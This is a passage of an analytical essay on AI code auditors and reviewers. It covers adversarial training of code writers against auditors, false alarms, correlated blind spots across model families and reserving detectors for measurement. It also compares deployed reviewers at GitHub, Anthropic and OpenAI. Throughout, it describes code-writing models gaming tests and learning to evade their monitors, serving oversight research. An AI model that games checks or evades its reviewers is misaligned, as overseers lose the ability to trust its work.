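The opening example assumed no false alarms, but an adjudicator that errs will confirm, and so reward, some reports against correct code. Let c be the share of correct programs that draw such a report. The writer's penalty is then proportional to

b · d + (1 − b) · c

With c = 0.05, the penalty in the opening example starts at 0.16. Halving the bugs lowers it to 0.105, and halving the detection rate lowers it to 0.10, so the writer now gains slightly more from evading detection than from fixing bugs. The auditor's incentives also get worse, because it earns a growing share of its reward from the adjudicator's errors as the writer improves. A quarter of its confirmed reports are wrong at the start, and 43% are wrong after the writer has halved its bugs.

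Adjudicators also miss real bugs, and neither model's reward reflects a bug that the adjudicator can't confirm. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. Those tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. A developer who measured b with the weaker tests would underestimate the silent failures.

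An auditor can also learn to recognise a feature that merely accompanies defects in its training data. Beigi and colleagues tested for one such shortcut. They had chosen their examples of cheating partly by the direction in which a response moved the reward model's activations, so the auditor might have learned only that direction. They built a test set that reversed the usual relationship between the direction and cheating. On this set, the AUC of a simple detector based on the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than chance, but the full auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

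That rules out only one shortcut. Beigi and colleagues' auditor could also have learned partly to tell the two sources of examples apart, since the genuine ones came from an existing dataset and the exploits came from the Hacker. In the second stage, however, every response came from the model in training, so the lower gaming rates there suggest that the auditor learned something more useful than how to identify the source. Pahwa and colleagues reduced the risk of this shortcut by having the same writers produce both the defective and the correct patches.

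### Shared blind spots

If the writer and the auditor misunderstand the same thing, d is low for that kind of bug before any training starts. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

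similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they did so on 91%, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

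In a test of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. When models graded answers, all nine judges favoured models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions).

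Choosing an auditor from another company may therefore help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another it averaged 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. On that second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, so most of the agreement remained between unrelated models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of judge.

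None of those measurements used code auditors, and results on checking solutions are more encouraging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification by a model from another family often helped more than verification by a model from the same family or by the solver itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested untrained reviewers on 30 files written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

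Only ten of Song's files were code. On those, Claude reviewing alone had the best combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. The study is small, has a single author, and scored the reviews with an unaudited matching program, so it gives little guidance on which model family to choose. It does show that many errors can go undiscovered even with a second family, since the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

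A second auditor helps only to the extent that it catches bugs the first one misses. In the opening example, one auditor leaves silent failures in 8% of programs. A second would lower this to 3.2% if it caught 60% of the remaining bugs, but only to 5.6% if it caught 30%. In either case, the developer pays to run two models and has to deal with false alarms from both. It would make sense to run both on real bugs and count how many both miss before paying for the second.

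### Refreshing the auditor

Retraining the auditor on the writer's latest programs is meant to restore d after it has fallen. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains monitors for cheating in code generation, describes a feedback loop in which training against a monitor changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. Old examples may be a poor substitute for new ones. Zhou and Tao cite research in which monitors trained on hacks that a model had been asked to perform could miss hacks that arose during reinforcement learning.

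Updating the auditor more often doesn't always reduce gaming. Beigi and colleagues normally updated it once for every five updates to the Hacker, and code gaming ended at 18.4%. Updating it once every three raised gaming to 24.1%, and once every ten raised it to 22.2%. Both results fit the earlier point that joint training works less well when either side gets too far ahead. Gaming also rose, to 25.0%, when they cut the store of past Hacker responses, which preserves old evasions, from 1,000 to 250.

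Refreshing the auditor takes computing time (about 72 hours on eight graphics processors in one set of experiments) and requires a steady supply of newly labelled bugs. It also makes detection counts harder to compare, because a change from one month to the next could come from the writer or the auditor. Running the old and new auditors on the same stored programs would show how much of the change came from the auditor.

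Another way to raise d is to train the writer to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) did this for models' written reasoning and tested the trained models on held-out coding problems. With looser limits on the training, a frozen monitor could catch more hacks, but with substantially more false alarms on honest programs.

### Train on a detector or keep it for measurement

A detector that never supplies reward gives the writer no reason to evade it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an analogy. If someone asks strangers to translate a French phrase, those who succeed probably speak French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to anyone who can say a particular French sentence, people will look it up, and success will be little evidence that they speak the language.

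In the post's hypothetical, nine in ten ideas for training an AI would produce a misaligned one. Suppose, similarly, that nine in ten training methods produce a writer whose code has many hidden bugs, and that a held-out auditor passes 90% of good writers and 10% of bad ones. A writer that passes then has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. According to the post, the argument weakens if good outcomes are rarer and the test is poorer. If only 1% of candidates are good and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a pass raises the chance from 1% to about 2%.

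*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows how to keep the two uses apart. One judge supplied the reward, and three other monitors evaluated the result. The study also used the training reward on validation data to choose which version of the model to evaluate, so the evaluation monitors did not influence that choice. Separate monitors can still share a blind spot with the training judge. Hidden tests, if they are good, are a stronger check on code because they measure b directly, as they did for Zhou and Tao.

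A detector reserved for measurement cannot be used to improve the model that writes the code. If Beigi and colleagues had used their auditor only for measurement, their Llama-3.1-8B would have gamed the tests 56.9% of the time instead of 18.4%. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues that developers should train on some signals and reserve others, and that what they leave out determines both how well they can measure the result and how many resources retraining will take. Cundy and Gleave combine the two approaches. They consider training with a detector safest if the detector catches more than 90% of violations, the model stays close to a trusted reference, and additional held-out monitoring checks whether the model has adapted to it.

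Repeated use also makes a reserved detector less reliable. If a developer retrains the writer after every failed check and stops at the first pass, this process selects for writers whose bugs the detector misses. A detector that passes one bad writer in ten would pass at least one of ten independently trained bad writers about 65% of the time.

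## What trained auditors add to the oversight of machine-written software

People who never train a model can still use an auditor. Those responsible for a piece of software must decide which changes to accept, often without time to read them all, and an auditor can flag the changes most likely to be defective. How much time this saves depends on what fraction of its alerts are right.

### Rare bugs and false alarms

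Let b be the share of changes that are defective, d the share of those that the auditor flags, and f the share of correct changes that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Pahwa and colleagues work out an example for their AWS auditor, which trained against writers that hid security flaws. On the application used in training, it can catch 84% of defective patches while flagging 10% of correct ones. For 1,000 changes, the calculation goes as follows:

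| | 5% of changes defective | 1% of changes defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 50 | 10 |
| Detections (84% of these) | 42 | 8.4 |
| Correct changes | 950 | 990 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 95 | 99 |
| All alerts | 137 | 107.4 |
| Precision | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Even at the higher bug rate, more than two-thirds of the alerts are false. On applications outside its training data, the auditor catches only 53.0% of defective patches at the same false-alarm rate. About 22% of its alerts there would be correct if 5% of changes were defective, and about 5% would be correct if 1% were.

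An auditor with low precision can still save work. If 5% of 1,000 changes are defective, a person who reads only the 137 changes the auditor flags does about a seventh of the reading and still sees 42 of the 50 defective ones. When bugs are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more bugs does. At a bug rate of 1%, catching every defective change would raise precision only from 7.8% to 9.2%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 14.5%.

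Whether an alert is worth someone's time also depends on what a missed bug would cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer and express the benefit of showing a finding as

P(correct) · C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) · C_false alarm

Whether an alert is worth checking depends partly on how much time a real finding saves, how long any finding takes to check, and how much more time a false one wastes. Suppose these are ten hours, half an hour and half an hour. An alert from the auditor in the table then saves about 2.2 hours on average when 5% of changes are defective, but wastes about 0.2 hours when 1% are. If a missed flaw would waste hundreds of hours, as a security breach might, even alerts that are right 8% of the time are worth checking.

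Developers may not do this calculation. Trębacz and colleagues expect them to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, so OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms.

### What deployed reviewers catch

Companies usually call the auditors in their products "reviewers", and many customers use them routinely. More than 12,000 organisations run GitHub's Copilot reviewer automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on real code changes, but each measured its own product and defined success differently.

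GitHub has the most detailed figures. It tests reviewers on a benchmark introduced in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). The benchmark contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories (Help Net Security, *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026). GitHub compiled a list of known issues from human reviews, later fixes, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and assessed each issue against the same rubric. A reviewer scores a hit when its finding matches an issue on the list, so the catch rate covers only bugs that people or software had already found.

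A reviewer may also report a real bug that isn't on the list. GitHub has an AI judge assess these extra findings and publishes a separate set of scores that includes them. To compare reviewers, GitHub relies mainly on recall, the share of listed issues that each one finds.

The public leaderboard lets users decide how much recall should count relative to precision. It combines precision P and recall R in the score

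F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where a higher β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one reviewer has a precision of 90% and a recall of 40%, and another has 50% and 70%. At β = 0.5 the cautious reviewer leads by 0.72 to 0.53, but at β = 2 the other one leads by 0.65 to 0.45. There is no single best reviewer unless everyone agrees on the cost of a false alarm.

In December 2026, GitHub published results for reviews that combine several models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the benchmark's critical bugs, at a budget of $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The gain of 4.9 percentage points equals about one in eight of the critical bugs that the best single-model setup missed, and the pair still missed about a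 third of the known critical bugs.

GitHub also tested three versions of the product on live pull requests:

| Version | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, filtered by a vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

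The Lite and Balanced tests covered 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company. The Max test covered 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so its higher catch rate comes partly from different code. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to a real issue, 75%. That is far above the precision in the AWS example, but GitHub counts bugs of every kind, which are much more common than hidden security flaws.

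Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. After Anthropic began using the system internally, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines.

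Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but they may have ignored other incorrect findings without marking them. None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed the code after 52.7% of review comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. These rates measure how useful the comments seemed, since an author may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real bug for later.

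Readers cannot use GitHub's 75%, Anthropic's figure of under 1% and OpenAI's 52.7% to rank the three products. Even tests on the same code can give very different results. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that Greptile's reviewer caught 82% of bugs in Greptile's own test but 45% in a competitor's test on the same five repositories. Greptile's test had only 50 bugs, but a gap of 37 points is too large to be due to chance alone. DeepSource also sells code review, so it has an interest in doubting competitors' figures. *CR-Bench*, an academic benchmark, found that review agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful comment.

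### Trained or only prompted

Of OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, only OpenAI describes training a model specifically to review code. It first gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, which helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Dedicated training then improved the results further. GitHub's reported gains came from running general-purpose models several times and filtering their findings. Anthropic describes how its agents work together but doesn't mention special training. OpenAI also treats prompting a general model as a workable option, since its *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives developers a GPT-5.5 prompt for building their own reviewer.

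None of the three companies describes training its deployed reviewer and its writer against each other. OpenAI comes closest, because its writer and reviewer are the same underlying model trained on different tasks. But the deployed reviewer is separate from the checks that supply the writer's reward.

Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the verifier used in training separate from the deployed reviewer. First, the two work under different conditions. During training, a false alarm matters less than a missed bug, and the verifier can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to work from incomplete descriptions, and people stop using it if it is wrong too often. Second, a code-writing model trained heavily against one verifier could learn an overcautious or stylised style that makes its code harder to review. The separation keeps the deployed reviewer partly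 independent of the training reward, like a held-out auditor, although the two may miss the same bugs if they share a model.

OpenAI also watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own review. It has no direct measure of this, so it compares how often the reviewer raises useful issues on code from Codex and on code from people. It concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The comparison could miss evasion, because a bug the reviewer never flags produces no comment for an author to act on. If Codex shifted towards such bugs, the reviewer's remaining comments could be just as useful as before.

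The evidence for adversarial training therefore still comes from research systems, which use much less capable models. None of the three companies reports testing whether it would improve a deployed reviewer.

### Checking one claim instead of a whole change

A single failing input shows that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible failure. If an auditor searches for failing inputs, the person overseeing the software has the much smaller job of checking what it finds. For example, someone who can't read Python can still see that a function is wrong if it returns 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, since the median should be 2.5.

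A less capable judge can oversee a more capable writer if the auditor reports something the judge can check. For example, if the auditor says that a web request reaches a database operation without a permission check, the judge can read that one path instead of the whole application. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its login system. The engineer fixed the problem after the reviewer pointed it out, and said they wouldn't have noticed it alone.

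OpenAI tested how much computation its reviewer needs to find problems in code by giving it different token budgets on a set of issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues with a small fraction of the tokens used by the model that wrote the code. A bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

This test favours the reviewer, because a similar model had already found every issue in it. Cutting the budget hurt the reviewer's performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so the savings are smaller on the code that most needs automated review.

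A quick search can also leave people with a lot of checking to do. Help Net Security describes a study by the security company Forescout in which automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Validation took about 80 more hours and confirmed 99 of them, or about 32%, which is close to the 31% in the AWS example. The validation time works out to roughly 15 minutes per candidate, or 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability. If each candidate had come with an exploit that a machine could run, much of the 80 hours might have been unnecessary.

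Vaughan (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, summarises a paper in which the Qwen team at Alibaba argues that checking whether code matches what someone wanted has become harder than writing it. This argument applies when the judge is unsure what the software should do, so it doesn't contradict the median example, where everyone agrees on the right answer.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the person who asked for `median` was choosing a typical order from a list and needed one that someone had actually placed. For [1, 2, 3, 4], they could use 2 or 3 but not the average, 2.5. An auditor that treats 2.5 as the correct answer would then report a bug that isn't there, and a reference solution built on the same assumption would confirm the false report.

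A mistake is hardest to notice when the code and its description share it. Anthropic's reviewers compare a change with its stated intent, which may come from the pull request's description. If the writer misunderstood the request and also wrote the description, the code and the description will agree, and the reviewer will have no conflict to report. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes Claude as the main author and reviewer of the company's code, with engineers setting the intent and giving final approval. Under that arrangement, people need to check that the description matches what they asked for, even if they never read the code.

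An auditor can sometimes help by asking a question. "Should an even-length list return an average or an existing element?" is a useful comment even though no test can confirm it. But the reward rules for test-writing auditors give no credit for such a question, and a product tuned to avoid false alarms may filter it out.

### Flaws that no test expresses

A program can pass every reasonable test and still be a poor addition to a project. To measure how often this happens, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Possible reasons for rejection included poor code quality, failure to do the intended job, and breaking other code.

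Some objections to a code change concern whether it should be made at all. GitHub leaves it to developers to decide questions such as whether to split a service in two or build a feature. No test input can expose a wrong decision of this kind. A model can offer an opinion, but the person in charge would have to know the project well enough to judge it.

Reducing noise in reviews can also leave design problems unreported. Anthropic's internal reviewers discard comments that concern only style or tidying up. That makes sense for any single change, since few developers want to delay a release over duplicated code. But over thousands of changes, these small problems can make software hard to maintain, and no individual review would have raised them.

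People also learn about a codebase by reviewing it. In an October 2026 post, summarised in Japanese in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic names finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code as the two purposes of code review. An auditor can do much of the work of finding problems, but a team that reads less of its own code may be less able to judge the auditor's reports.

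### Flaws spread over many changes

Suppose one change adds a function that deletes a user's bookmarks and relies on the calling code to check permissions. A month later, another change lets visitors call that function from a web page. Each change could look reasonable in review, but together they let any visitor delete any user's bookmarks. The exploits used to train the AWS auditor cover only flaws introduced in a single patch, so they include none that arise from a combination of changes like this.

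A reviewer can catch more bugs when it has access to the rest of the code. In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different family to check its coding agent's work. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a case in which new code stopped writing a value to a database while three other files still read it. The change would have broken email confirmation without raising an error. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

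A related problem is that two changes can each pass their tests but fail together. Anthropic's internal system guards against this with a merge queue, which reruns the automated checks against the latest version of the codebase before accepting a change. This catches the failure only if one of the checks covers it. If nobody wrote a test for deleting another user's bookmarks, the queue would accept both changes.

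Another option is to audit the whole codebase at intervals, regardless of what has changed. GitHub offers such scans, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). The standard version selects files and functions within a time limit, so it may not look at the right pair. A deeper version for major releases is in private preview. Searching a whole repository is also difficult. The auditor that Pahwa and colleagues trained separately for this task, using a different base model, found only 23 of 172 published vulnerabilities.

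The same article cites a study by New Relic, a monitoring company, in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as engineers' peer-reviewed code. Some of these issues became visible only under real traffic or when services interacted. Careful monitoring and a quick way to undo a change protect against those better than another review does.

### When the reviewer is silent

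A clean review provides some reassurance, but people can easily overestimate how much it lowers the risk of a defect. In the AWS example with 5% of changes defective, 0.9% of the unflagged changes on the training application would still be defective. On unseen applications, the figure would be 2.7%, so a clean review would only about halve the risk.

Whether people respond by reading less carefully matters a great deal. Suppose that a person reviewing alone finds a share h of the bugs, that the auditor finds a share d, and that they make their mistakes independently. The shares of bugs that get through are

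person alone: 1 − h

person and auditor, with the same care as before: (1 − h)(1 − d)

person who reads only flagged changes: 1 − d

The last line assumes that the person recognises every bug the auditor points out. With h = 60% and d = 53%, the person alone misses 40% of the bugs. Adding the auditor reduces that to 19% if the person keeps reading everything, but raises it to 47% if the person stops reading unflagged changes. In the second case the auditor makes the software worse, though it also saves a lot of time. If the person was already skimming and found only 30% of the bugs, relying on the auditor would be an improvement.

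Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same system, Trębacz raises this risk again, along with the possibility that models learn to game the checks. OpenAI reports fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer has helped overall. In the CriticGPT experiments, bugs the critic invented sometimes misled the people using it. But neither those experiments nor the data from company practice measure how carefully people read code after a reviewer reports nothing.

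Human attention was also limited before these tools arrived. In the company whose developers doubled their output, a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in internal testing. The test covered commands an agent proposed, not code changes, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. Still, someone who has to approve hundreds of requests could plausibly stop reading them properly.

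Anthropic has since reduced the human role. When it launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that a person still had to decide whether to approve a change. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that by November, customers could let a new agent approve routine changes under a policy they had written. Anthropic advises most customers to run this agent in an observe-only mode first.

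On Anthropic's Claude Code team, a classifier sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and features that only employees can use, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. A second classifier can flag a change for an additional human reviewer even when its risk level doesn't require one. This focuses human review on the changes where a bug would do the most harm, but a dangerous change might get no human review if both classifiers underestimate its risk.

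Anthropic tracks production incidents and reverts (changes that someone had to undo) to see whether the system is working. From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that needed reverting fell by more than 40%. Exactly doubling the pull requests and cutting the share by exactly 40% would still have raised the number of reverts by a fifth. The fall in the share is good news, but without a comparison group, better models or smaller changes could also explain it. Dormant security flaws wouldn't appear in the figures until someone found them.

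GitHub's live catch rate is more easily distorted when people rely too much on the automated reviewer. In an earlier production test, GitHub measured recall by how much additional human review was needed. If the newer estimates use the same method, people who stop looking for bugs will find fewer of the ones the reviewer missed, and its estimated catch rate will rise even if the reviewer has not improved.

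A better check is to have people closely read a random sample of unflagged changes. Agarwal and colleagues propose this kind of random review to keep auditors honest, but it can also be used for measurement. If 1% of unflagged changes are defective, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no defective changes, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. A company that merges thousands of changes a day could afford 300 careful readings a month. The result depends on how well the readers find bugs, and they may miss the same subtle ones as the auditor.

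### Debate when nothing can be run

Researchers have proposed using debate to settle disputes about design or intent. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to follow an argument they could not have produced.

Suppose a writer speeds up an application by storing each user's permissions for an hour. The auditor objects that someone whose access is removed by an administrator could keep using the application until the hour is up. The writer's side replies that removing access also clears the stored permissions, and cites a line of code as evidence. The judge now has to check one line instead of assessing the whole design. If that line doesn't clear the permissions, the auditor can point this out, which narrows the dispute further.

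Debate helps less when the two sides disagree about values, such as whether the extra speed is worth the extra complexity. It also fails if neither side notices a problem, which is more likely when both are the same model or models that make similar mistakes. Using the judge's verdicts as a training reward would also teach both sides to say whatever persuades the judge. The contractors who checked mathematical solutions became worse at spotting wrong ones after a model had been trained to make its solutions convincing.

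*AACR-Bench* (2026) lists debate among the methods researchers have tried in automated code review to make reviews more thorough and objective. This is a more modest use than having a weaker judge settle questions that no test can decide. The CriticGPT experiments give some reason for caution, because critiques did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct program and an incorrect one. However, the critics did not answer each other, so the experiments did not test a full debate.

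The deployed systems already include something like a single round of debate. In GitHub's Balanced version, one reviewer raises an objection and another looks for evidence against it. In an example from GitHub, the first reviewer warned that an application could crash when a product was missing, and the second dropped the warning after finding that another file handled the case. A higher share of comments identified real issues in Balanced than in Lite, which uses a vote. The rebuttal may not be the reason, because the two versions differ in other ways, including a sixfold difference in cost. A model also makes the final decision, and GitHub's results don't show whether a person given both sides would judge correctly.
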